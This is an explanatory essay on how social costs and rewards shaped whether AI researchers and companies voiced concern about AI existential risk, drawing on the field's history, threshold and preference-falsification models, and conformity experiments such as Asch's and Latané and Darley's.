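# Respectability and AI risk: how social costs and rewards shape whether researchers and companies act

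## What respectability means here, and how AI risk gained standing

A few computer scientists have warned since the 1950s that machines might one day take control from the people who built them. The gravest form of that worry is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. For decades, most people who built or studied AI left the subject to novelists and philosophers. One social explanation is that talk of extinction sounded silly, which is bad for a career. It is still unclear how much of the silence this explains and how much had more ordinary causes, and the evidence is patchy.

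A machine learning researcher two years out of her doctorate might have read the arguments about AI risk and privately think the risk is serious. At a conference poster session, a professor who may sit on a hiring committee next spring asks what she thinks of the talk of AI taking over. She could tell him, or she could laugh or say something true and harmless about biased training data, then return to her poster. At a company, she might face the same choice in a meeting with her manager about a release date. Some real researchers have been in something like her position. Rahtz (2017), a young researcher in Zürich, described in *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?* the "persistent sense of unease" that had come with joining the field. We know about this unease because Rahtz published a signed article in a professional newsletter, whereas a researcher who laughed the question off would have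 left no record of her concern.

Respectability here means the standing of a view or action among the people whose opinion matters to someone's career. A person can openly hold a respectable view at little social cost. Social cost is the reputation, relationships, work or influence a person loses when others see her say or do something, and social reward is what she gains. A company that delays a release for more testing, or lets in outside evaluators, may look responsible to one audience and timid to another.

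Legal and financial penalties differ from social costs because they depend on written rules that someone has to enforce, as when a company sues a former employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement, or withholds shares. Colleagues can show disapproval without any such rule. The tenth person to break a contract also faces about the same threat as the first, whereas a social cost usually shrinks as more people visibly bear it. The categories overlap in some cases. A researcher whom colleagues stop taking seriously may lose a grant, and a company with a reputation for recklessness may lose recruits and then money.

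Respectability is not evidence of truth. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, likes an example that appears in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Alexander 2015), a blogger's collection of prominent researchers' statements. The physicist Ernest Rutherford confidently asserted that nobody would ever feasibly extract atomic energy, and less than twenty-four hours later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's view was entirely respectable, but it was wrong. Neural networks were also out of fashion for years before they became the basis of modern AI. Still, plenty of disreputable ideas deserve their reputation, and the lesson of Rutherford's mistake also applies to worries about AI, which don't become more likely to be correct just because they gain standing.

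### Four reasons for saying nothing

Suppose the researcher laughs the question off because she fears what the professor will think. If similar fears generally keep people quiet, they should express different views on an anonymous form or to a close friend than in front of colleagues. The difference should be largest among people whose jobs depend on others' goodwill and smaller among the tenured and the famous. It should also shrink somewhat when someone influential speaks first.

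Many of her colleagues who laugh along may simply think the worry is mistaken. If their disagreement is sincere, we would expect them to give the same answer in private and in public, usually with reasons, and to change their minds when AI systems change. A change of mind that follows a famous colleague's is harder to interpret. It could mean that speaking has become safer, but it is also reasonable to give some weight to what a well-informed colleague believes.

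If financial interest keeps people silent, we would expect those with shares in a company, or with a grant that depends on enthusiasm for AI, to say less than equally worried people without them, even where nobody would think worse of them for talking. If competitive interest is the cause, we would expect a company to resist a costly safety measure when it alone would have to pay for it, and to accept the same measure once its rivals must adopt it too. Resignations are a poor test of whether money or social pressure kept someone quiet, because a person who speaks out after leaving a company has left both the salary and the colleagues behind.

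Other people think speaking out would achieve nothing. They might discuss their worry freely over lunch, under their own names, yet never sign a letter or object to a release. Anonymity should make little difference to them, but they should be more likely to act when they have a chance to affect the outcome, such as a pending law or a decision on which their objection would count.

One person can have several of these reasons at once, and one reason can lead to another. Few people read up on a subject their colleagues laugh at, so low standing can cause a lot of honest disbelief. An anonymous survey would correctly record that disbelief as sincere disagreement but would not show its cause.

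### From 2009 to 2016

AI researchers were sceptical of AI risk at first, but some did discuss it. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scholarly society in the field, considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. According to the summary reprinted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), the panel's members doubted this would happen. They also doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers.

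Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, chaired a panel called "What If We Succeed?" at one of the field's main conferences in August 2013. In his slides, *The Future of AI*, he asked why researchers were doing AI at all and suggested that success would be the biggest event in human history. *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013), a record kept by another speaker, lists a recent president of AAAI, the developer of Google's driverless car, and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied existential risks. A research journal paid for the event. So the subject was hardly forbidden, but Russell's position was about as secure as an academic's gets, and what he could safely say is weak evidence of what a doctoral student could say.

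The wider public heard the argument in 2014. In May, Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote in The Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They complained that little serious research was being done outside four non-profit institutes. Three of the four men sat on the advisory board of one of those institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to a University of Cambridge notice (2014), so they were less independent of one another than they may have seemed. That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far more capable than people could, by default, pursue goals incompatible with human survival. Money was still scarce. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*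 (2015) put the annual budgets of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at about $1 million each, though Elon Musk had by then given $10 million for research grants.

Support from famous people did not settle whether AI risk deserved to be taken seriously, because critics could always ask for better names. Alexander recalls that in 2007 people told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in AI risk. Once Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates had voiced concern, critics replied that no real expert in AI shared it. Alexander answered with a list of senior researchers. The list is useful but loose, because he included anyone who expected superintelligence soon, even the roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomed the prospect. He later called the general pattern a "respectability cascade" (2021), in which people with no standing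 to lose voice a taboo view first, survive the attacks, and so make it safer for slightly more respectable people to follow. The history of AI risk fits this pattern only roughly, since Alan Turing had predicted in the 1950s that machines would take control, and Russell spoke before Musk did.

Two items in Alexander's collection bear directly on the fear of social cost. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, opened a statement on superhuman AI by saying he was at risk of "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". He evidently felt a social cost but wrote the statement anyway. Russell reported something stronger, that senior people who had never shown concern in public were telling him in private that the field should take the issue very seriously. Fear of social cost would produce this gap between public and private views, but the report is second-hand,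 comes from an advocate, and gives no names or numbers. Some of those people may also have kept quiet merely because nobody had asked them.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, is the best-known voice on the other side. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared working to prevent evil AI with working on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation might be a real problem there hundreds of years from now, he said, but nobody could work on it productively today. He saw no realistic path from current software to anything dangerous, and he thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he made the same comparison on stage a year later. His disagreement seems sincere. He gave reasons and stuck to them, and he volunteered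 that AI would displace workers, which would be odd if he were trying to protect the industry's image. His job still gave him an interest in the conclusion. Whatever he intended, the short version of his remark kept the joke and dropped the reasoning. Because a good joke is harder to disagree with, some people's honest disbelief can become a social cost for others in this way.

Other critics were blunter. Yampolskiy's survey of sceptics quotes the terms "comical", "paranoid", "AI weenies" and "nerd Apocalypse" from their writings. Yampolskiy is an advocate who calls some of his opponents deniers, so his selection is not neutral, though he also catalogues dozens of their substantive objections. He reports that after a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its writers with concerns that such work could harm the field's development and funding.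 Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, had warned in 2013 that "hype killed AI four times in the last five decades". Disappointed expectations had led to cuts in research budgets before. In both cases the stated fear was for the field's funding and progress. The researchers may not have feared for their own reputations, although a colleague who received such a message might have found it hard to tell the difference.

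Some audiences were less dismissive of AI risk than others. In 2015 Russell drew a standing-room-only crowd at a meeting of American physicists for a lecture on the future of AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). The abstract of a lecture he gave in Cambridge that year, CSER's *Future of AI*, acknowledges that some in mainstream AI dismissed the concerns. Researchers also argued about the risk in public. When the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued in 2016 that experts saw no threat, MIT Technology Review soon published a rebuttal, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

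### A field that left out its own worst case

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described five engineering problems, using examples such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it was never instructed not to. They argued that accidents could be discussed productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligence. This gave researchers a way to work on safety and publish the results at good conferences without mentioning extinction. The following summer, Grace (2017) called worry about AI "no longer a fringe view" in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, but cautioned that a collection of big names is hard to interpret without knowing how many big names there are.

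Four years later the worst case was still missing from the technical literature. In June 2020 Critch and Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. Their preface offers four possible reasons:

- The problem involves so many present and future stakeholders that any single researcher would struggle to pursue it.
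- Computer science had no culture of evaluating, in publications, the harm a new technology might do.
- Most of the relevant work also bears on smaller safety and ethics problems, so researchers explain it through those, for the sake of concreteness.
- The idea first became popular as a science-fiction trope, and sensational press coverage deterred some academics.

Only the fourth is plainly a social cost. The first is close to futility, the second is habit, and the third is convenience, though a nervous author would also say "for the sake of concreteness". Critch and Krueger offered these as possible reasons and had not measured any of them. They later call for attention to whether AI researchers "feel comfortable honestly expressing" their views to each other and to the public, and suggest using social science to find out.

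David Krueger, the second of those authors, recalls in his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, that AI researchers were at first unaware of the concern about extinction, then actively hostile to it, and then, through the later 2010s, grudgingly willing to treat AI safety as a legitimate topic. He says the mockery gave way to polite indifference, and few colleagues took up the subject even out of curiosity. This is the view of one committed participant. Krueger thinks extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course, as Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, and he initiated the 2023 public statement on extinction risk. He now works full-time on his own campaign and has said that he tries to write his daily blog posts in an hour or two.

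Krueger's own account gives respectability a smaller role than one might expect. Interest in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, took off around 2020 because the methods made large language models more useful and so had commercial value. Students wanted to work on it while their professors called it a waste of time. Then in 2021 and 2022, as the models improved, professors who had been in the field as long as Krueger began telling him that they feared extinction and asking what they should do. The rise in interest around 2020 looks like a response to rewards, many of them financial, while the professors seem to have changed their minds because of new evidence. Krueger was also the obvious person to approach with such a fear, so he would have heard it more often than most. *Facing AI extinction*, a magazine article he published in 2023, attributes the earlier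 dismissiveness mainly to culture and history. After several cycles of hype and disappointment, researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and many did not know the arguments for the risk.

Krueger still thinks fear played a part. The memoir describes the version of AI safety that won acceptance as "sanitized", with extinction left out, and describes "an aura of taboo" that lasted into the 2020s. Researchers who were worried about extinction would drop hints to see how the other person reacted. Krueger believes this held back acceptance of the risk. The hinting is at least a specific behaviour that he says he saw, and fear of social cost explains it best of the four explanations, because someone who thought the risk was nonsense would have nothing to hint at, and someone who thought talk was useless would have little reason to sound out others. Hinting can also leave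 two worried people each believing they are alone, if both wait for the other to speak first.

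## Models of why people stay silent and when they speak

Two worried researchers who each wait for the other to speak first may both be acting sensibly. In a simple model, a researcher speaks when she would gain more than she would lose by speaking, and the loss shrinks as more colleagues speak. She might gain a safer decision, or just the relief of not pretending.

Suppose the social penalty for speaking alone is 100 units, and each colleague who has already spoken reduces it by one. A researcher who values speaking at 71 units stays quiet until 30 colleagues have spoken, when the penalty has fallen to 70. Her threshold, the number of others who must visibly act before she will, is 30. A colleague who values speaking at 101 units has a threshold of zero and will speak alone. Someone who sincerely thinks the risk is nonsense puts no value on warning about it, so he stays silent however many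 others speak.

The same threshold rule can describe people who stay silent because they would lose money or because they think speaking is futile. This makes the rule widely applicable, but it also makes motives hard to identify. A researcher who would lose her shares by speaking would lose them however many colleagues joined her. Another may think that one objection is useless but that forty might stop a release, so speaking seems more worthwhile to her as more people do it. She waits for forty others, as does a frightened colleague with a threshold of 40, and observers can't tell the two apart by when they speak.

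### Hiding a view

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) asked why some revolutions surprise almost everyone and then look inevitable. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, the CIA judged in a study that his position was very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest. Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, which means misstating one's private views in public because of social pressure. Iranians who disliked the government hid it while the opposition looked weak, and so misled the government, foreign observers and one another.

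In Kuran's model, each person privately prefers some point x between 0, the government's programme, and 1, the opposition's. She then picks the public position y that gives her the highest total of two things:

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is reputation, the rewards and punishments for being known to hold position y, and it grows with the share of people who openly hold the same position. N is integrity, the satisfaction of saying what she thinks, and it shrinks as y moves away from her private view, x. She supports the government in public as long as the extra reputation outweighs the discomfort. People with the strongest private views suffer most from pretending, so they should be the first to speak up for a cause and the last to desert it. Kuran's examples are political, but *Preference Falsification* (Sunstein, 2025) describes the idea as extending to beliefs.

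Kuran's formula leaves out any benefit from changing the government, because one ordinary person has a negligible effect on who rules. In effect, he assumed that people speak once reputation and integrity favour it, even though no one can change the outcome alone. That assumption is reasonable for a country of millions, but less so for a laboratory of 100, where one senior person's objection might delay a release.

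People have to guess how much support the opposition will get, and their guesses affect the result. In one of Kuran's examples, the tipping point is 20%. If people expect 15% to support the opposition openly, fewer than that do, so expectations fall until nobody does. If they expect 25%, more than that come forward, and the number rises until everyone has. Private discontent alone cannot start this process. In another example, a fifth of the population favour the opposition as strongly as the model allows, yet none of them supports it openly.

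When many people hide a view or don't mention it, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which many people hold the view but each believes that few others do. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72% believed that most white people in their area favoured it. Local differences cannot explain the gap, because if only 15% favoured segregation nationally, at most about 30% could have lived in areas where a majority did. But part of the gap may be preference falsification in the survey itself, if some respondents hid their own support for segregation from the interviewer.

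Pluralistic ignorance can arise without anyone lying. If 60 of a laboratory's 100 staff worry about a release and none of them brings it up, each worried person sees 99 colleagues who seem calm. An anonymous poll would correct that impression cheaply, but people rarely organise one. Kuran's explanation is that polling takes time and money, and most of the benefit goes to others.

### A laboratory of 100 staff

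Even when people can see exactly who has spoken, the outcome can depend on tiny differences among them. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might break out. The same model applies to 100 staff at an AI laboratory deciding whether to object openly to a release.

Suppose 100 people each have a different threshold, from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 objects first. The person with threshold 1 sees one objector and joins. The person with threshold 2 then sees two objectors and joins, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

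If the one person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still objects, but everyone else is waiting for at least two objectors, so nobody joins. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, a change no staff survey would detect. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. A visitor to the two laboratories might similarly conclude that the first had a courageous culture and that people at the second had no worries.

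Granovetter's general formula is short. If r(t) is the share of people who have spoken by step t, and F(r) is the share whose threshold is r or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops when F(r) = r. The formula needs the whole distribution of thresholds, and the average is not enough to predict the outcome.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. If its standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about six people out of 100 end up acting, but just above that value nearly all of them do. He also considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population in which every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. A crowd has a 37% chance of containing nobody with threshold 0, in which case nobody acts, and a 14% chance of containing exactly one such person and nobody with threshold 1, in which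 case only that person acts. So in about half of these crowds, at most one person acts. Two laboratories that recruit from the same pool and face the same pressures could therefore differ greatly, by chance, in how many of their staff speak up.

### Knowing what others know

The staff in Granovetter's model watch each other but never talk about what they would do. If they did, the second laboratory might not stay stuck. Its two people with threshold 2 could find out over lunch that each needs two other objectors. The first objector already counts as one, and they can be each other's second. They speak up together, which makes three objectors, and the rest follow as before. *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe, 1999) argues that the simple model exaggerates how fragile collective action is because it assumes that information only flows one way. The hints that Krueger saw worried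 AI researchers drop to each other would be a cautious way of sharing this kind of information.

Talking only helps if people also know what their listeners know. In Chwe's example, each of four people will act only if at least three of the four do. If they sit in a square and each talks only with the two people beside her, each learns that three people, including herself, are willing. Nobody acts, though, because each person doesn't know whether the one opposite her is willing. If that person weren't, her neighbour would know of only two willing people, himself and her, and would stay at home. With the same number of conversations, three of the four could instead all talk with one another while the fourth talks with just one of them. Each of the three then knows that the other two also know all three are willing, so the three act and the fourth does not.

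This result depends on the strict assumption that people act only when they are certain that enough others will. Someone willing to act on a good guess might also act in the square. Still, the example shows why people may not act on a fact even when all of them know it. The four people in the square lack common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. For example, if a worried researcher emails 50 colleagues by blind copy, each of them learns her view, but if she makes all 50 addresses visible, each also learns that the other 49 received it.

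Chwe uses the idea to explain a puzzle about volunteers for Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. Acquaintances spread news faster than close friends do, because close friends mostly know the same people. Yet taking part was correlated with having a close friend among the potential volunteers, but not with having an acquaintance among them. Chwe's explanation is that a person's close friends tend to know each other, so they can know what the others know. The evidence is only suggestive, since the correlation with close friends disappeared once the analysis included membership of organisations such as churches and civil rights groups. Chwe thinks close friendships and organisation membership may both indicate a group whose members know that the others want to act.

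Common knowledge helps only people who want to join in once others do, not those who would rather let colleagues take the risk and still benefit from the safer release. Companies in a race may also be free riders, if each would prefer its rivals to slow down while it carries on.

### Counts, pledges and respected colleagues

The laboratory with one speaker could also be stable with everyone speaking. If all 100 staff objected, each would see 99 others objecting, which is enough for everyone, so nobody would want to withdraw their objection. They are stuck at one speaker only because they start from silence and nobody is willing to be the second to object.

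An anonymous count of staff opinion may lead more people to speak, depending on why they were silent. Suppose the director announces at a staff meeting that 80 of the 100 staff privately think the release is unsafe. If people feared disapproval because they thought most colleagues disagreed with them, the announcement reduces that fear for everyone at once. In Kuran's model, people act on the support they expect, so all 100 speak once staff expect two objectors. But if people want to know which colleagues will openly object with them, the count doesn't help because it names no one, and the laboratory still has one speaker.

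A survey can also show that few people are worried, in which case silence continues for a good reason. Kuran adds that news of hidden discontent may start a revolution or prompt the government to prevent one. Managers who see the survey result could likewise fix the problem or make it harder to object.

Conditional pledges address the fear of going first more directly. Staff sign a confidential statement, and an organiser publishes it only if at least 50 people sign. In the stuck laboratory, exactly 50 people have thresholds of 49 or less. Each of them can sign safely, because her name will be published only alongside at least 49 others. Once the list is published, the remaining 50 join one by one. But the pledge needs all of the first 50, so if one of them is away, the organiser publishes nothing.

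A more flexible scheme asks each person to write down her threshold, and the organiser then publishes the largest group whose thresholds are all met. If everyone is present, that group is all 100 people. If the person with threshold 40 is away, it is 40 people. Both schemes need honest answers and an organiser whom staff trust not to leak the names. A successful pledge wouldn't prove that fear had kept people quiet, since it would work equally well for staff who thought a lone objection was useless.

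A respected person who speaks early can have the same effect as a second objector. If the person with threshold 0 is a famous scientist whom everyone counts as two people, both colleagues with threshold 2 join at once and the rest follow. A famous scientist with a threshold of 40 makes no difference, unless something such as a secure job leads her to speak early.

Granovetter worked through a similar case. A man will join a riot once half the crowd has joined. He sees 48 rioters among 100 people, which is not enough. But 20 of the 100 are his friends, and 15 of those friends are rioting. If he counts each friend twice, the total comes to 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins.

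Granovetter's simulations give less reason to rely on influential people. When members of the stuck crowd gave extra weight to their own friends, the number of rioters rarely rose above five or ten. In the original crowd, where all 100 people would otherwise have rioted, the same weighting made a single rioter the most common result under most settings. Friends who hold back also count double, so a respected colleague's silence can discourage people as much as her speech encourages them.

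Kuran describes revolutionary leaders as publicising hidden discontent, changing what people privately want and raising the rewards for joining. A senior AI scientist who voices alarm could do all three in one interview, as well as making it safer for others to speak.

### When the crowd is wrong

People who learn from each other's decisions can be entirely honest and still all be wrong. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who are unsure what is true and treat earlier decisions as evidence. The model includes no social pressure. An informational cascade begins when it makes sense for someone to follow those before her whatever her own evidence suggests.

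Suppose the 100 staff announce, one after another, whether they think a new system is dangerous. Before any testing, the system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each person runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and hears the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them.

1. The first person has only her own test, so she announces its result.
2. The second person can work out what the first test showed. If his own test agrees, he gives the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.
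3. Suppose the first two have both said "dangerous". The third person knows that the first test indicated danger and that the second probably did. Even if her own test indicates safety, the evidence on the other side is stronger, so she says "dangerous" too.
4. Her verdict would have been the same whatever her test had shown, so it tells the fourth person nothing new. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that.

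If the first two people disagree, the third is in the same position as the first, and the process begins again. With tests that are right with probability p, the chance of ending in the wrong cascade approaches (1 − p)(2 − p) / 2(1 − p + p²). For p = 0.7 that is about 25%. So whether the system is safe or dangerous, there is roughly a one in four chance that nearly the whole laboratory will judge it wrongly. A single person relying on her own test would be wrong 30% of the time, so 100 people in sequence do hardly better than one. If they had pooled their 100 test results, they would almost never have been wrong.

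Similar behaviour occurs outside the model. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, cite research on patients who turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. An AI researcher could dismiss the risk of extinction because a generation of professors did, or fear extinction because prominent scientists do, even if she had no fear for her reputation. A public letter, such as the one from AI company staff in 2026, could gather signatures through a cascade, through safety in numbers, or because each signer had good independent evidence. The number of signatures does not show which of these happened, and in a cascade 100 signatures might rest on the evidence of two people.

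Publishing test results along with the verdicts would prevent most of this trouble, because people could then take each new result into account. A modest piece of new public information can also reverse a cascade, since everyone in it is relying on a small amount of evidence. The bandwagons in Kuran's model are harder to reverse, because each new member adds to the pressure on the rest.

Social pressure can also make people say or do things they privately disagree with. In another of Kuran's examples, everyone ends up publicly supporting the revolution, including some who privately prefer the old government. Granovetter mentions interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing cars was right or even want to do it much. They stole because none of them could admit reluctance without losing status. If alarm about AI became the respectable view in a laboratory, sceptics there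 would have the same reason to keep quiet as worried staff do elsewhere, and a show of hands would exaggerate how worried people were.

### What would count against the models

Nobody can observe a person's threshold before she acts. She may not know it herself, and it changes with the situation. A researcher might need two allies to raise a concern in a meeting but fifty to sign a public letter. We can estimate thresholds from the order in which people acted, giving the tenth speaker a threshold of nine, but Granovetter admits that this is circular if we then use the same events to test the model. The order can also mislead. In Chwe's simulations of 30 people, those who acted early tended to have low thresholds, but those who acted late did not necessarily have high ones, because some of them had not heard about the others.

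Granovetter describes David Dozier's attempt to avoid this circularity in a study of when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how thresholds depended on women's characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. When those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model predicted worse than ordinary statistical methods. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many predictions were close to perfect. But some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their choices, so these were not true forecasts. A similar study of AI researchers would need detailed records of who spoke, when, and whom they had already heard speak.

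Memories are a poor substitute for such records. Kuran points out that after a revolution it is prudent to exaggerate one's part in it, and that many people move back the date when they lost faith in the old order. A professor who now says she was privately worried about AI in 2012 may be remembering correctly, but she also has a social reason to say so that she didn't have then.

Granovetter's model would be of little interest if nearly all thresholds were 0% or 100%, because people would then be acting independently of one another. He borrows the sociologist Max Weber's example of people on a street who all put up their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain. The release of a powerful AI system could similarly change many researchers' minds at once. If isolated researchers changed their minds in the same month as well-connected ones, the new system would be a better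 explanation than a bandwagon. Laboratory tests of conformity can also check whether people are affected at all by how many others are doing something.

A survey or a field experiment could test the other models. If researchers are falsifying their preferences, their anonymous answers must differ from their signed ones. Pluralistic ignorance cannot be the explanation if researchers guess their colleagues' views accurately. If Chwe is right, a message that colleagues read together should produce more action than the same message sent to each of them privately. In a cascade, people should privately believe what they say in public, but should change their minds when they see the evidence behind the earlier verdicts.

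Kuran's theory is the hardest to test. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019) reports computer simulations designed to test it, which required the researchers to specify the theory more fully than Kuran had. Simulations can show which conditions make sudden shifts likely, but not whether a particular group is hiding its views. Finding that out requires measuring people's private views before a shift happens. Without such measurements, the theory can fit any outcome, because a defender can say that people who stay silent have hidden concerns that haven't reached a tipping point, and explain a sudden outcry by saying that the tipping point has been reached.

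## Experiments on conformity and speaking up

Experimenters can control some of what historians of revolutions have to guess. They can script what everyone in a room says and does, except for one person who doesn't know about the script, and record how that person behaves. The best-known experiments of this kind used students, married Saudi men, online volunteers and members of the American public. None used AI researchers, so applying the results to AI means generalizing from other people in other situations.

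### Wrong answers in company

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each subject sat with six to eight confederates, who posed as subjects but worked for Asch. On some rounds the confederates all named the same wrong line aloud before the subject's turn. Asch's 123 subjects gave the wrong answer on 36.8% of these rounds (Franzen and Mader, 2023, *The power of social influence*).

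Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2021 with 210 people on the campus of the University of Bern, using five confederates per group. When the confederates answered correctly, almost nobody made a mistake. When they answered wrongly, subjects without a cash incentive made mistakes 33% of the time, with rates from 10% to 47% across rounds. Other replications have mostly found an effect too, though often a smaller one. A review of 44 close replications put the average error rate at 25%.

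A randomly chosen half of the Bern subjects earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their error rate was 25%. The small reward therefore weakened the group's influence but did not remove it. Franzen and Mader leave open whether a larger reward would. AI researchers are seldom paid for being right about extinction, and some may gain financially by agreeing with their employer.

Asch also gave some subjects a single ally, a confederate who named the right line, and errors fell sharply. The ally resembles the second objector in Granovetter's crowd, who enables others to join. If the same holds in an AI laboratory, the second person to object to a release could matter more than the tenth. Franzen and Mader's replication did not test the effect of an ally, because its confederates were always unanimous.

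Most disputes about AI are less clear-cut than the length of a line. After the line task, the Bern subjects also answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, again after most of the confederates had answered. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects agreed. When the confederates said the opposite, only 29% of subjects said that unions should have more power. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. The questions were mild, though, and Franzen and Mader suspect that many subjects had rarely thought about them. A professor of machine learning has probably thought harder about AI than the students had about these questions, and so may be less easily swayed.

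The subjects may have conformed because they feared looking odd, or because they took the others' answers as evidence. Fear is the more natural explanation for an easy line task, where subjects can see the right answer. In an earlier experiment by Richard Crutchfield, which Franzen and Mader review, 19% of people answering alone agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, but 58% did when they believed others had agreed. Fear explains less of this result because Crutchfield kept the answers anonymous, so nobody in the group could think less of a dissenter.

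Conformity also depends on how difficult the task is. When Baron and colleagues offered subjects up to $20 for accuracy in identifying people they had seen, conformity fell by about half on an easy version of the task but rose on a hard one. The sample was only 90 people, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who badly wants to be right has a good reason to follow the group when she can't work out the answer herself. Forecasting the effects of advanced AI is harder than either version, so some of the agreement among researchers is probably honest deference, as in an informational cascade. The effect of group pressure on hard questions may also be less consistent than the line experiments suggest. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* cites work by Lalancette and Standing that found mixed results when the task was more ambiguous than comparing lines.

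The Bern subjects were also strangers to the confederates and had nothing to lose once they left the room. Colleagues might exert more pressure, because they can affect a career for decades. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which students conformed more to a majority from their own group than to one from outside it. But Franzen and Mader point out that friends may tolerate dissent better than strangers do. In PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023), they said they would like the next studies to examine influences including occupation and social reputation, the two that matter most for a researcher deciding what to say at a conference.

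### Smoke in the waiting room

Unlike Asch's subjects, who had to answer when their turn came, a worried employee can say nothing. Bibb Latané and John Darley tested a situation closer to the employee's in 1968. They asked people to fill in questionnaires in a room, then released white smoke through a wall vent. Of the people who were alone, 75% told the experimenter, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan. When participants sat with two confederates who glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires, only about one in ten reported it.

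The difference may have arisen because participants who stayed seated worried about looking foolish, or because they decided from the others' calm that the smoke was harmless. Money cannot explain it, since nobody stood to lose any by reporting the smoke, and futility is a poor explanation because the experimenter was close by and could do something about it. The experiment does not show whether fear of embarrassment or a belief that the smoke was harmless kept participants seated. Similar uncertainty could arise in a meeting about an AI release, where a newcomer sees ten untroubled colleagues and can't tell whether they have checked the system or are also waiting for someone to speak.

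Another of Latané and Darley's experiments points to a different reason for inaction. Participants heard what seemed to be someone having a seizure. Among those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went to help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Participants could not see the other listeners' reactions, so calm faces can't have misled them. More likely, each person left the problem to somebody else. Staff at an AI company might do the same if they assume that the safety team will object, and their silence would look like fear to an outsider even if nobody was afraid.

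People in a room filling with smoke have minutes to react, and most already know what smoke means. An AI researcher has years to read, ask questions and find others who share her worry, which should make her less dependent on how the people around her react. But her calm colleagues can also explain why they are calm, and hearing their reasons for years might persuade her, rightly or wrongly, in a way that two silent strangers could not.

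### Telling people what others think

Asch instructed his confederates to disagree with the subject. In ordinary life, people who seem to disagree may privately agree, and telling everyone so might be enough to change how they act. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives take jobs.

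Researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of 30. The men in each session came from the same area, and the average man knew 15 of the other 29. On their phones, the men answered anonymously whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then guessed how many of the others in their session would agree, with a $20 prize for the closest guess. Overall, 87% agreed, but the average guess was 63%.

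A randomly chosen half of the men then saw the true figures for their own session. Next, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with employers. Of the men who had seen the figures, 32.0% chose the service, compared with 23.5% of those who had not. The increase came from men who had not overestimated support, whose sign-ups rose from 21.4% to 33.5%. The figures made no significant difference among men who had overestimated it.

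The researchers telephoned three to five months later and obtained usable answers about 381 of the wives.

| What the husband reported | Not shown the figures | Shown the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
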